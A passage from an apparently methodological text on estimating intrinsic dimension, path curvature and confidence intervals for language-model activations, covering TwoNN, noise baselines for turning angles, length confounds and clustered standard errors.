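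Some series need a window almost as long as the series itself. Hegger and colleagues recommend giving up on the dimension estimate for these, because the series hasn't covered the set it is supposed to represent. Deep layers of language models may well produce such series, given the flat tail that Cagnetta and Acevedo found across the whole context.

Thinning is an alternative to the window. Before applying TwoNN to a simulation of an RNA molecule, Facco and colleagues kept one configuration every 6 nanoseconds, for a total of 9,512. Keeping every fiftieth token of a 300-token chain would leave only six states, and these would still share a chain and a prompt.

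A study with many chains can take the easier option of ignoring all neighbours from the same chain. The same rule can extend to prompts, so that the analyst searches for each state's neighbours only among states from the other 49 prompts. In the running example with one state per chain, this discards 2% of the pairs.

Even with the exclusion rule, a state's two nearest neighbours can both come from the same other prompt. Suppose the closest other prompt has a tight cluster of chains about 10 units away, with the nearest two at 10.0 and 10.1. The log of the ratio of these distances is 0.00995, which an even cloud of about 100 dimensions would typically produce. The rule may therefore replace an estimate that was too low with one that is far too high.

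### One chain per prompt

The problem disappears if the sample contains only one chain from each prompt, because no two states then share a prompt. The analyst can choose each prompt's chain at random and repeat the draw many times, as for the participation ratio. In each repetition, the analyst looks for neighbours only among the 50 sampled states, at a fixed token position, and gets 50 values of ln μ. The estimate is one divided by the average of all these values across repetitions.

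Choosing 50 chains at random from the pool isn't equivalent, because on average about 63% of them would share a prompt with at least one other chosen chain.

The repetitions average out the effect of randomly choosing one chain per prompt, but they don't add prompts, and 50 states are a small sample of a surface with many dimensions. Binnie and colleagues note that some estimators are known to approach the true dimension only if *k* grows without limit while *k*/*N* shrinks towards zero. With *k* between 10 and 20, each neighbourhood in a sample of 50 covers 20% to 40% of the states and is hardly local. TwoNN is the better choice here because its neighbourhoods cover only 4%.

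The density may not be uniform even as far out as the second neighbour. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2ᵈ times as many points, so with 10 dimensions the study would need 51,200 prompts instead of 50. When data are this sparse, the estimates are usually too low. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, recommend treating them as lower bounds when the dimension is high.

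### A case where the window is wrong

Excluding pairs of points that are close in sequence can make a dimension estimate less accurate. Koo and Ju (2026), in *Finite-size occupancy scaling of apparent fractal dimensions in stochastic trajectories*, estimated the correlation dimension of random walks in four-dimensional space. The path of such a walk has dimension 2 in the limit of very small steps. They got 2.00 from a random subsample of the points with no pairs excluded. When they excluded pairs less than 100 steps apart, the estimate rose to 3.09.

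Koo and Ju explain that the window suits data in which researchers measure a single quantity over time and reconstruct the system's state by combining successive values into vectors. Consecutive vectors are then close because of how the researchers built them. In a walk observed directly, however, successive points are close because the path connects them, so excluding those pairs removes part of the shape.

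The estimate probably rose because removing the pairs close in time left only pairs separated by many random steps. The sum of those steps can point anywhere in the four-dimensional space, so the number of these pairs closer than a small ε grows roughly as ε⁴. The slope therefore moves from 2, the dimension of the path, towards 4, the dimension of the region that the walk moves through.

Activations are also observed directly, so the objection could apply to them. But whether to count neighbours from the same chain depends on the researcher's claim. If the claim is that each answer follows a simple path, those neighbours are part of the evidence and should be included. If the claim is that the model's states occupy a low-dimensional region, they should be excluded, because the path only shows the order in which one chain moved through that region.

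The choice follows from the same question as the unit of observation: what would be new if someone repeated the study?

| Claim about | Neighbours should come from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The path of one answer | The same chain | The result depends on the spacing of the steps |
| Answers to one prompt | Other chains from that prompt | Other prompts may have a different dimension |
| States for new prompts | Other prompts, with one chain from each | Too few states, so the estimate is too low |

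The walk is a single benchmark with one window length, so the size of the shift wouldn't carry over to other data. But it shows that a window can move an estimate away from the correct value as well as towards it.

### Precision

Because ln μ is exponentially distributed, its standard deviation equals its mean, and the average of *N* independent values has a relative standard error of 1/√*N*. TwoNN's estimate is the reciprocal of that average and has about the same relative error, so its standard error is about *d*/√*N*. At a dimension of 20, 10,000 independent states give a standard error of 0.2 and a 95% interval of about 20 ± 0.4. With 50 independent states, the standard error is 2.8 and the interval is about 20 ± 5.5.

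The log ratios are never quite independent, even when the states are. Two states that are each other's nearest neighbours have the same *r*₁, and a state in a dense region can be the neighbour of several others. One remedy is to thin the sample until no two states share a neighbour, but Denti and colleagues cite earlier work in which this barely changed the estimates.

For the Levina–Bickel estimator the overlap is greater, because each state belongs to about *k* neighbourhoods. Levina and Bickel give the variance of the estimate at a single state as *d*²/(*k* − 3), and argue that the *N* estimates behave like *N*/*k* roughly independent groups. With 10,000 independent states and *k* = 20, there are 500 groups. If the estimates within a group were identical, the overall average would have variance *d*²/(17 × 500) and standard error *d*/92. This is close to TwoNN's *d*/100, so using ten times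 as many neighbours doesn't make the estimate ten times as informative.

Levina and Bickel also simulated normally distributed data and calculated the standard deviation as if all the estimates were independent. The result was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual standard deviation. Overlap between neighbourhoods can therefore make a standard error somewhat too small or too large, but the effect of prompts is much larger.

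### Why ρ doesn't give the effective sample size

For an average or a participation ratio, a formula containing ρ converts 10,000 chains into an equivalent, smaller number of independent ones. No such conversion works for nearest-neighbour estimates, because they depend only on the ratios of the smallest distances, while ρ depends on all the variance in the data.

Suppose every state's neighbours come from its own prompt and ρ is 0.5. Moving the prompts ten times as far apart would increase the between-prompt variance a hundredfold and raise ρ to 0.99. The distances within each prompt would stay the same, so neither the estimate nor its variation from sample to sample would change. But smaller values of ρ can matter a great deal if they determine whether the neighbours share a prompt.

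When all the neighbours come from a state's own prompt, the methods for averages still apply to the log ratios. In a made-up case, chains vary along 10 dimensions for half the prompts and 20 for the other half. The average log ratio is 0.1 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. The overall average is 0.075, which gives an estimate of 13.3 (the harmonic mean of 10 and 20). The variance of the log ratios is 0.000625 between prompts and 0.00625 within them, so the ρ of the log ratios is 0.09, regardless of the ρ of the states. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.09, or about 19, and the standard error of the dimension is 0.64, compared with 0.13 from the formula *d*/√*N*.

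This corrects the interval for a claim about how answers to a typical prompt vary, but it doesn't correct bias if the claim is about differences between prompts. For one-chain-per-prompt estimates, the 50 log ratios share neighbours across prompts, so their prompt averages aren't independent either. Resampling whole prompts is the natural way to get an interval, but it creates duplicate states that have to be handled.

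### How high a dimension the data can support

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, show that *N* points can't support a correlation dimension estimate above about 2 log₁₀ *N*. *N* points form about *N*²/2 pairs. Measuring the slope over a tenfold range of distances requires some pairs at the short end of the range, which has only about one pair for every 10ᵈ at the long end, where *d* is the dimension. If there are fewer than 10ᵈ pairs in total, there are probably none at the short end. Ignoring the factor of 1/2, setting *N*² = 10ᵈ gives the limit *d* = 2 log₁₀ *N*.

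The limit is 13 for 3 million independent states, 8 for 10,000 and 3.4 for 50. For a claim about new prompts, the limit in the running example is much closer to 3.4 than to 13, because pairs of states within a prompt don't help measure the distances between prompts.

The factor of 2 depends on the tenfold range. An analyst who accepts a slope measured over a twofold range could estimate dimensions up to about 11 with 50 points, but would have less reason to believe that the slope is constant.

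The limit also doesn't apply directly to TwoNN, which fits no slope over a range of distances. With 2,500 points spread evenly over a 14-dimensional cube with its opposite faces joined, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 13.9, about twice the 6.8 that the formula allows. TwoNN can exceed the limit because it assumes even density. In 20 dimensions, the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's averages 20/19, so the second is only about 5% farther away. Slightly uneven spacing can therefore change the estimate considerably, and activations are much less evenly spaced than points in a simulated cube.

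Other estimators face a similar trade-off. In simulations with 1,000 points on spheres, Levina and Bickel found that their method, the correlation dimension and an older regression method all underestimated higher dimensions. The correlation dimension had the smallest bias, but its standard deviation was at least ten times that of the Levina–Bickel estimator.

### Plotting the estimate against sample size

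A single estimate doesn't show whether more data would change it. Facco and colleagues therefore divide the data into subsamples of a given size, average their estimates, and plot the average against subsample size. Neighbours are farther apart in smaller subsamples, so the plot also shows how the dimension depends on scale. A plateau suggests that the estimate has settled at a meaningful value.

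They tested this on 50,000 points from a flat plane with a little random noise in 20 other directions. At about 1,000 points the plot levelled off at 2, the dimension of the plane. With more points, neighbours were so close that the noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. With very few points it fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line.

A larger sample can give a worse dimension estimate. Denti and colleagues made 5,000 points by adding noise to a spiral curve in three dimensions. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99, although the curve has a dimension of 1. For images of the handwritten digit 2, Facco and colleagues found that the estimate plateaued at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images and was higher with all 1,032.

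In clustered data, the study design can produce a plateau in the plot. A random subsample of *n* chains from the running example contains about *n*/50 companions from the same prompt for each chain. At 500 chains that is about 10, enough for all of TwoNN's neighbours to come from that prompt. The curve may then be flat from 500 chains to 10,000, which looks like convergence but is evidence only about the dimension within prompts. The extension of TwoNN by Denti and colleagues, which uses more distant neighbours instead of smaller subsamples, would reach the same boundary between prompts once it uses more neighbours than a chain has companions.

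Two plots avoid the confusion. The first varies the number of prompts, for example from 10 to 50, with one chain from each. If the curve rises all the way to 50 prompts, the study has too few to settle the dimension, and the last value is best reported as a provisional lower bound. If the curve is flat, the estimate has some support, although 10 to 50 is a short range and 50 independent states still give a standard error of 14%.

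The second plot keeps all 50 prompts and varies the number of chains from each, for example 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 200. For TwoNN, a sharp dip in the estimate at two chains, followed by a different level from three onwards, suggests that the neighbours have switched from other prompts to the same one. For the Levina–Bickel estimator, the change should come as the number of chains passes *k*. If the curve stays level, either few neighbours share a prompt or the dimension within prompts is about the same as across them.

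## Curvature of paths and of surfaces

Researchers use the word "curvature" for at least four properties of activations, and a value for one gives little information about the others. Noise also makes a path look more bent than it is, and sampling more chains doesn't remove this effect.

### Four quantities with one name

The *turning angle* compares each step of a path with the next. If *x*ₜ is the state at token *t* and *v*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ is the step leading to it, the angle at token *t* is

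arccos[*v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₊₁ / (|*v*ₜ| |*v*ₜ₊₁|)].

*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021) averages these angles over a sequence. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages their cosines and calls the result "temporal curvature", so a higher value means a straighter path. The two averages can correspond to different angles. For example, angles of 0° and 120° average 60°, but their cosines, 1 and −0.5, average 0.25, which is the cosine of 75.5°.

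*Menger curvature* is one divided by the radius of the circle through three points. For points *A*, *B* and *C*, it equals

4 × (area of the triangle) / (|*AB*| |*BC*| |*AC*|).

When both steps have length *s* and the turning angle is θ, Menger curvature simplifies to 2 sin(θ/2)/*s*. Unlike the turning angle, it doesn't depend on the spacing of points on a circle. But doubling the length of every state halves it, so values from two layers or two models aren't comparable unless the analyst rescales the states first.

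*Bending across layers* describes the path of a single token through the network. The turning angle has the same formula, with layers in place of tokens, and each step is what one layer adds to the residual stream. This is easily confused with comparing token paths at different depths, where the analyst computes the turning angle over tokens at layer 1, then at layer 2, and so on.

*Surface curvature* belongs to the shape on which the states lie. Near any point of a smooth *d*-dimensional surface, we can set up coordinates *u*₁ to *u*_d along the surface and measure its height in a direction perpendicular to it. With suitably rotated axes, the height is approximately

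½(κ₁*u*₁² + κ₂*u*₂² + … + κ_d*u*_d²),

and the numbers κ are the principal curvatures in that perpendicular direction. A sphere of radius *R* has two principal curvatures of 1/*R*, while a cylinder has one of 1/*R* and one of 0.

The *scalar curvature* is (Σκ)² − Σκ², summed over all directions perpendicular to the surface. It depends only on distances measured within the surface. It is 2/*R*² for the sphere and 0 for the cylinder, since a flat sheet can roll into a cylinder without stretching. It is also 0 for any curve, because with one κ the two terms cancel. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts therefore has zero scalar curvature, even though it bends sharply through activation space.

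### The noise baseline for turning angles

Let *D*(*k*) be the average squared distance between states *k* tokens apart. The vector from *x*ₜ₋₁ to *x*ₜ₊₁ is the sum of two steps, so its squared length is |*v*ₜ|² + |*v*ₜ₊₁|² + 2*v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₊₁. Averaging over the chain and rearranging gives

average cosine ≈ *D*(2)/(2*D*(1)) − 1.

The approximation is good when the steps have similar lengths. Under it, the average turning angle depends only on how much farther apart states are at a separation of two tokens than at one.

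- On a straight path with even steps, doubling the gap quadruples the squared distance, and the cosine is 1.
- In a random walk it doubles the squared distance, and the cosine is 0, or 90°.
- If the states are independent it makes no difference, and the cosine is −1/2, or 120°.

The last value can arise without any tendency to turn back. Three independent points in a space of many dimensions are nearly the same distance from one another, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. Its inner angles are about 60°, so a path along two of its sides turns by about 120°.

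Now suppose the states follow a path with steps of length *s* and turning angle θ, and each state also has independent noise with total variance σ². Noise adds 2σ² to the squared distance between any two states, so *D*(1) = *s*² + 2σ² and *D*(2) = 2*s*²(1 + cos θ) + 2σ². The formula above then gives

measured cosine ≈ (*s*² cos θ − σ²) / (*s*² + 2σ²).

| Noise variance σ² | True angle 0° | True angle 30° | True angle 90° |
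|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (0°) | 0.87 (30°) | 0.00 (90°) |
| 0.1*s*² | 0.75 (41°) | 0.64 (50°) | −0.08 (95°) |
| 0.5*s*² | 0.25 (76°) | 0.18 (79°) | −0.25 (104°) |
| *s*² | 0.00 (90°) | −0.04 (93°) | −0.33 (109°) |
| 7*s*² | −0.40 (114°) | −0.41 (114°) | −0.47 (118°) |

When the noise variance equals the squared step length, the measured cosine between successive steps of a perfectly straight path is zero, the same as for a random walk. At seven times the squared step length, the cosine is −0.4, about the value of a published "coherence" score that a later section examines. At that noise level, the cosines for a straight path and one that turns at right angles differ by only 0.07, compared with 1 without noise.

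A measured cosine of −0.4 establishes little about the true angle θ. Solving the formula for θ gives cos θ = 0.2σ²/*s*² − 0.4, so θ could be anywhere from 114°, with no noise, to 0°, with σ² = 7*s*².

When Hénaff and colleagues show an animal the same image twice, the neurons respond differently, but a language model that reads the same text twice in the same way computes the same states. Noise here means whatever part of a state the neighbouring states don't share, such as a part that encodes the current word. That part is real and repeatable, and it counts as noise only for a claim about a smoother path underneath. A researcher who wants to describe it shouldn't subtract it.

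Chains without any underlying path also give negative cosines. If the states fluctuate around a fixed average with lag-one autocorrelation φ and geometric decay, *D*(*k*) is proportional to 1 − φᵏ, and the cosine is

(1 − φ²)/(2(1 − φ)) − 1 = −(1 − φ)/2.

This is −0.05 when φ is 0.9 and −0.4 when φ is 0.2.

More data doesn't solve these problems. Suppose the 50 prompt averages in the running example have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√50 ≈ 0.007, and a test against zero gives a tiny p-value. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.0007, but the mean would stay near −0.4. Zero is the value for a random walk, so rejecting it doesn't establish that the model reverses direction.

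### Testing at wider spacings

An analyst can tell the explanations apart by recomputing the angle using only every *k*th token. Over *k* tokens, a straight path covers *k* times the distance while the noise stays the same, so the distance soon exceeds the noise. A random walk covers only √*k* times the distance, and a stationary series eventually stops getting farther from its starting point. Each of the three processes below has a cosine of −0.4 at *k* = 1.

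| Process | Every token | Every 3rd token | Every 10th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, σ² = 7*s*² | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Random walk, σ² = 2*s*² | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Stationary, φ = 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The entries come from the formulas above, with *k*²*s*² as the squared step for the straight path, *ks*² for the random walk, and φᵏ in place of φ. Wide spacing also skips over any real bends shorter than the gap. Reporting the whole curve of cosine against *k* is more informative than choosing one spacing. Angles from studies with different spacings are not directly comparable.

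Shuffling the states of a chain is a popular but weak control, because almost any series in which neighbours resemble each other will have a higher average cosine between successive steps than its shuffled version. After a shuffle, states two positions apart are on average no farther from each other than neighbours, so the expected cosine is about −1/2 whatever the original chain looked like.

A baseline can also be wrong because the two directions being compared are computed from a shared state. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to the states of the last few words and compared its direction with the step to the current word. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the average absolute cosine was 0.44 with a window of three words and 0.39 with five. The chance baseline was 0.029, the expected absolute cosine between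 two random vectors with 768 entries.

The step to the current word starts at the last state in the window, so the step and the fitted line both depend on that state. With three states, the slope of the fitted line is (*x*ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ₋₃)/2, and the step is *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁. If all states were independent, the slope and the step would have an expected dot product of −σ²/2 and lengths of about σ/√2 and √2σ, which gives a cosine of −0.5. The same calculation for five states gives −0.45. The absolute values, 0.50 and 0.45, are both higher than the measured values.

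At the next step, which shares no state with the window, the cosine falls to 0.10. Barenholtz concludes that direction does not persist beyond one word at this layer and that the measure captures local continuity. Independent states would also produce this drop.

In the final layer, by contrast, the cosine is 0.61 for the current step and stays at 0.54 for the following three. A shared state can't explain this, but a few dominant coordinates could. Random directions in three dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.5, so steps that vary mainly along two or three axes would have absolute cosines about that high without any persistence. None of this affects the paper's main result, that words far from the extrapolated line took people slightly longer to read, because that analysis doesn't use the baseline.

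Liang and colleagues measured turning between the successive messages of a dialogue, with one state per user message. Median cosines were negative for most combinations of task and model, and they interpret this as each update reversing the previous one. The calculations above give negative values even without reversal, as long as each message adds something specific to that message to the state.

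The comparison between groups is more useful. Failed dialogues had lower average cosines than successful ones in all six combinations, by 0.03 to 0.15. Taking the difference removes any baseline common to both groups, but not the effect of a change in noise. For a straight path, raising the noise variance from 1 to 1.2 times the squared step length lowers the cosine from 0 to −0.06. Failed dialogues may therefore change direction more, or their messages may just be more varied. Either way, the measure had some practical value. It was used with a measure of how much the states spread out to decide when the model should reason at greater length, which raised success on a customer-service benchmark from 24.1% to 39.6%.

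### Straightening in brains and language models

Interest in the straightness of these paths comes partly from neuroscience. If the visual system turns a video into a straight path of neural activity, it can predict what comes next by extending the line. Hénaff and colleagues tested this in macaque primary visual cortex by showing single video frames in random order and then putting the responses back in the video's order.

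They report that curvature estimates in high-dimensional neural spaces are severely biased, and they corrected for this in two stages. They first built a statistical model of the responses that included the variation neurons share from one showing to the next. They then used the model to calculate how easily the responses to each pair of frames could be told apart, treated these values as distances, and found the curvature that best fitted them. Ignoring the shared variation changed many estimates dramatically, raising some and lowering others.

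The second stage was a null model. They simulated a population of neurons with the same noise as the real one, but with a path exactly as curved as the video's path in pixel space. They ran the simulated responses through the whole procedure to find what the estimate would be if the brain did no straightening. They then subtracted this from the real estimate and called the difference relative curvature.

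In one example, the pixel path turned by 83° on average, the null model gave about 88°, and the neural path turned by 19°, so the curvature relative to the null model was −69°. Across 127 combinations of video and neural population, the median relative curvature was only −9.9°, and 23 combinations were individually significant. For artificial videos that faded from the first frame to the last, the median was +24.4°.

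The 127 combinations aren't independent. They came from seven populations and 20 videos, and the videos were 10 clips shown at two zoom levels. Relative curvatures at the two zoom levels had a correlation of 0.80. If we treat that correlation as ρ, the 20 videos are equivalent to 20/(1 + 0.80), or about 11, independent videos. Relative curvature also differed significantly between populations. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 is therefore probably too small for a claim about new animals and videos.

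In the same example, the pixel path turned by only 34° when projected onto its first two principal components, compared with 83° in the full space. A plot of a projection can hide most of the bending, and it can also produce smooth arcs from a random walk, so analysts should measure angles in the full space.

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories…*. According to *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Hosseini and Fedorenko showed that models progressively straighten the paths of sentences across layers, much as biological systems do with sensory input.

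Under the noise baseline, rising autocorrelation alone could reduce the average angle across layers, and any such study needs to address this possibility. In the first layers, a state mostly reflects the current token, so neighbouring states are nearly independent and the angle is close to 120°. Deeper layers mix in more of the context, which makes neighbours more alike. If φ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the cosine rises from −0.45 to −0.2 and the average angle falls from 117° to 102°, even though no path becomes straight in the ordinary sense. This change would still be a real property of the model. An average angle well below 90° is stronger evidence of straightness, because a stationary series whose autocorrelation decays geometrically can't produce it.

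Angles may also vary within a sentence. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) report straighter paths and a higher local dimension at the ends of sentences, followed by larger changes in the state. A larger step relative to the noise is enough to make a path look straighter. If σ² equals *s*², doubling the length of both steps raises a straight path's cosine from 0 to 0.5. Comparisons of angles at different positions should therefore include the step lengths.

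### Longer answers look less direct

*Directness* is the distance between the first and last states of a path divided by the length of the path. It is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that ends near its start. Unlike the average turning angle, directness depends on the path's length even when the process that generates the path stays the same.

After *T* steps of length *s*, a random walk has a path length of *Ts* but has moved only about √*T* × *s* from its start, so its directness is about 1/√*T*, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. For a stationary series with geometric decay, the displacement stops growing and directness is about 1/(*T*√(1 − φ)). Taking four times as many steps therefore leaves the directness of a straight line unchanged, halves that of a random walk and divides that of a stationary series by 4.

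Models write more on harder problems, so harder problems will seem to produce less direct paths. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* examines this on 500 competitive programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. It compares six reasoning-trained models with versions trained only to follow instructions. The difficulty scores come from a statistical model fitted to the successes and failures of 32 language models.

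The researchers saved a state every 10 tokens at five layers. For each problem they averaged directness over five runs, so each model's sample was 500 problems, not 2,500 runs. They then fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of answer length and correlated the residuals with difficulty.

On the programming problems, the median correlation for the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Harder problems thus tended to have less direct paths, but those paths were more direct than their length would predict.

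| Median correlation after correction | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

With 500 problems, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√499, or 0.045. The programming result is many standard errors from zero, but the mathematics results aren't clearly different from zero for a single model. On the logic puzzles, the effect is equally strong in both groups, so it can't come from reasoning training alone.

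A claim about reasoning training in general has a much smaller sample, the six reasoning models. All six had positive corrected correlations in programming, which would happen by chance 1 time in 64 if each sign were a fair coin toss (two-sided p = 0.03). But four of the six were trained on answers from the same model, DeepSeek-R1. If those four count as one, there are three independent signs and p is 0.25.

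The length confound also affects dimension. For the reasoning models in programming, the correlation between difficulty and the number of principal components covering 90% of a chain's variance fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction. The correlation between difficulty and TwoNN dimension went from −0.41 to +0.03.

### How much depends on the form of the correction

A straight-line fit to the logarithm of length is only one way to correct for length, and none of the simple processes above follows it exactly. The study also tried three others: a fit to one over the square root of length, a fit of log directness to log length, and a comparison of problems within groups of similar length.

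The gap between reasoning and comparison models in programming remained under all four corrections, but its size varied. The order of the models was less stable. Correlations from the square-root fit agreed closely with those from the main method (0.96), but those from the double-logarithm fit were unrelated to them (−0.003), and those from the grouped comparison were negatively related to them (−0.62). Claims that one reasoning model shows more of the effect than another are therefore unreliable.

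The study's second measure was the standard deviation of Menger curvature along a chain, which is high when a path is smooth in some places and sharply bent in others. The researchers found this measure more consistent across corrections because it ranked the models similarly. But its median correlation with difficulty in the programming reasoning models was −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four methods. The value near zero deserves weight because it appears to come from the grouped comparison, which doesn't assume any formula for the effect of length. Some association with length also remained after the main correction, so part of the −0.50 may still reflect length.

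Another approach is to cut every chain to the same number of tokens. This equalises the number of steps, but the first 300 tokens may contain all of an easy answer and only the start of a hard one.

It is also worth checking whether incorrect answers drive the result, because failures are more common on hard problems. The median correlation was +0.40 among correct programming answers and +0.10 among incorrect ones.

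### Five runs or thirty

For one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the researchers collected 30 runs per programming problem and compared the results with those from random subsets of five. The intraclass correlation (ρ) of directness was 0.80, one of the few published values for a geometric measure of activations.

The extra runs did very little to improve the estimate of average directness. With 500 problems and five runs each, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 and the effective sample size is 2,500/4.2, or 595. With 30 runs each, the effective sample size is 15,000/24.2, or 620. It cannot exceed 500/0.8 = 625, however many runs are added per problem.

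The corrected correlation with difficulty was more sensitive to the number of runs, at +0.51 with all 30 and an average of +0.44 with five (95% interval 0.37 to 0.49). Noise in each problem's average multiplies a correlation by the square root of the average's reliability, which is *M*ρ/[1 + (*M* − 1)ρ] for *M* runs. At a ρ of 0.80, the reliability is 0.95 for five runs and 0.99 for 30, so the correlation should have dropped only from 0.51 to 0.50.

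The drop is probably larger because 0.80 describes directness before the length correction. Much of the difference between problems was a difference in length, so the correction leaves a smaller between-problem share. Working backwards from 0.51 and 0.44 gives a ρ of roughly 0.3 for the corrected values. At that ρ, an average of five runs has a reliability of about 0.7, and correlations come out about 17% too small. The other five reasoning models had only five runs per problem, so their correlations are probably underestimates too. A pilot study should estimate ρ for the exact quantity that the main analysis will use.

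### Curvature profiles and shared templates

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Menger curvature to ask whether models represent the logic of an argument separately from its topic. GPT-5 wrote 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps and rewrote each one for 20 topics, such as weather or sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, for 2,430 texts in all. The researchers ran the texts through six open models and averaged the final-layer states over the tokens of each step, which gave one point per step.

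They then calculated the curvature at each interior point and correlated these profiles between texts. The average correlation was 0.46 to 0.58 for texts with the same logic, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the same topic and 0.12 to 0.17 for the same language. The states themselves, by contrast, were most similar between texts in the same language. When they shuffled the steps before one of the models read them, the correlation for texts with the same logic fell to 0.02.

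The crossed design is a strength because two texts with the same logic can differ in both topic and language. For a claim about logic, though, the sample is 30 templates. If each template has 81 texts, there are 3,240 pairs per template and 97,200 pairs with the same logic, but they all come from the same 30 arguments. Each correlation is also computed from only 6 to 14 curvature values.

Texts from one template may share step lengths as well as logic. If the fourth step is a short conclusion in one version, it is probably short in all of them. Averaging over *n* tokens with independent noise divides the noise variance by *n*, so points from short steps are noisier, and the path tends to look more sharply bent there. A shared pattern of step lengths could therefore produce similar curvature profiles across topics and languages, and shuffling the steps would destroy that pattern along with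 the logic. Correlating the step lengths in the same way as the curvature profiles, or rewriting the templates so that step lengths vary independently of the logic, would help to separate the effects of length and logic.

### What a surface estimate needs

To estimate surface curvature at a point, an analyst can fit a quadratic to nearby states. In each perpendicular direction, the fit needs one constant, *d* slopes, and *d*(*d* + 1)/2 coefficients for the squares and products of the coordinates. The total is

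1 + *d* + *d*(*d* + 1)/2.

| Dimension *d* | Coefficients per perpendicular direction | Increase in points needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 times |
| 2 | 6 | 4 times |
| 5 | 21 | 32 times |
| 8 | 45 | 256 times |
| 10 | 66 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 231 | about 1 million times |

A quadratic in 10 dimensions has 66 coefficients, more than the 50 independent prompts in the running example can determine. Infinitely many quadratics then pass exactly through all 50 points, including some with opposite curvatures. The limit for 50 points is 8 dimensions, where a quadratic has 45 coefficients. Even this limit assumes that all 50 points are close enough together for a quadratic to describe the surface between them.

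The last column of the table follows from that assumption. A quadratic leaves out cubic and higher terms, so the error in the estimated curvature is roughly proportional to the radius of the neighbourhood. Halving the error requires halving the radius, and keeping the same number of points inside the smaller neighbourhood requires 2ᵈ times as many points overall.

Those figures apply to states exactly on the surface. Noise makes estimates from small neighbourhoods much worse, because the rise of a curved surface shrinks with the square of the radius while the noise stays constant. In 10 dimensions, halving the radius in a fixed dataset multiplies the error from noise by 4 for this reason, and by another √1,024, or 32, because the neighbourhood contains about 1/1,024 as many points. The total increase is a factor of 128. At the radius that best balances the two sources of error, the error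 falls only as *N* to the power −1/(*d* + 6). At *d* = 10, halving it would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many independent points.

More chains from the same prompts are no substitute for more prompts, and they can make a spurious bend look certain. Suppose three prompts lie at positions −1, 0 and 1 along a flat surface, and the chains from each prompt share a random offset from the surface with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted curvature is *y*₁ + *y*₃ − 2*y*₂, where each *y* is the average height of one prompt's chains. The true curvature is 0, but the offsets alone give the fitted value a standard deviation of 0.1 × √6, or 0.24. With 200 chains per prompt, the average heights are known very precisely, so an interval computed from chains will often exclude zero.

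If the claim is about answers to a single prompt, the sample is that prompt's 200 chains. They could in principle determine a quadratic in up to 18 dimensions, which has 190 coefficients, but again only if all 200 states are close together.

Scalar curvature can be estimated without fitting, because it affects how many points lie within a given distance. On a sphere of radius *R*, the area within a distance *r* along the surface is 2π*R*²[1 − cos(*r*/*R*)], or about π*r*²(1 − *r*²/(12*R*²)). When *r* is half of *R*, this is about 1/48, or 2.1%, less than on a flat surface. A count of *n* independent points has a relative standard error of 1/√*n*, so even on a two-dimensional surface, the circle needs to contain 96², or 9,216, points for that difference to equal two standard errors.

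The method also requires the density of states to be even to within about 2%. Clustering by prompt makes it much less even than this. Chains from the same prompt add neighbours at short distances, so the number of neighbours within radius *r* grows more slowly than *r*², as it would on a surface with positive curvature.

Curvature is far easier to estimate when each point's position along the curve is known in advance. In the study by Gurnee and colleagues, each average belongs to a known character count, so they didn't have to estimate its position. A quadratic fitted to 15 neighbouring counts has three coefficients per direction, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom. To support a claim about new text, each average must still come from enough separate passages.

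## Confidence intervals from resampling whole prompts

A reported dimension or curvature needs an interval that reflects how much the value would change with new prompts. A formula gives this interval for an average. For other statistics, an analyst can imitate a new study by resampling the existing prompts, but the usual resampling method fails when the statistic depends on distances between neighbouring states.

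### The clustered standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model benchmarks, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. If *s*ₖᵢ is the value for chain *i* of prompt *k*, *s̄* is the overall average and *N* is the total number of chains, the formula amounts to

standard error = (1/*N*) × √( Σₖ [Σᵢ (*s*ₖᵢ − *s̄*)]² ).

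The inner sum adds the deviations within one prompt before squaring. The total is large if chains from the same prompt tend to deviate in the same direction, whereas the deviations of independent chains mostly cancel.

In the earlier three-prompt example for ρ (10, 12, 14; 13, 15, 17; and 16, 18, 20), the deviations from the overall average add up to −9, 0 and 9 within each prompt, so the standard error of the average is √(81 + 0 + 81)/9 = 1.41. Treating the nine values as independent gives 1.04.

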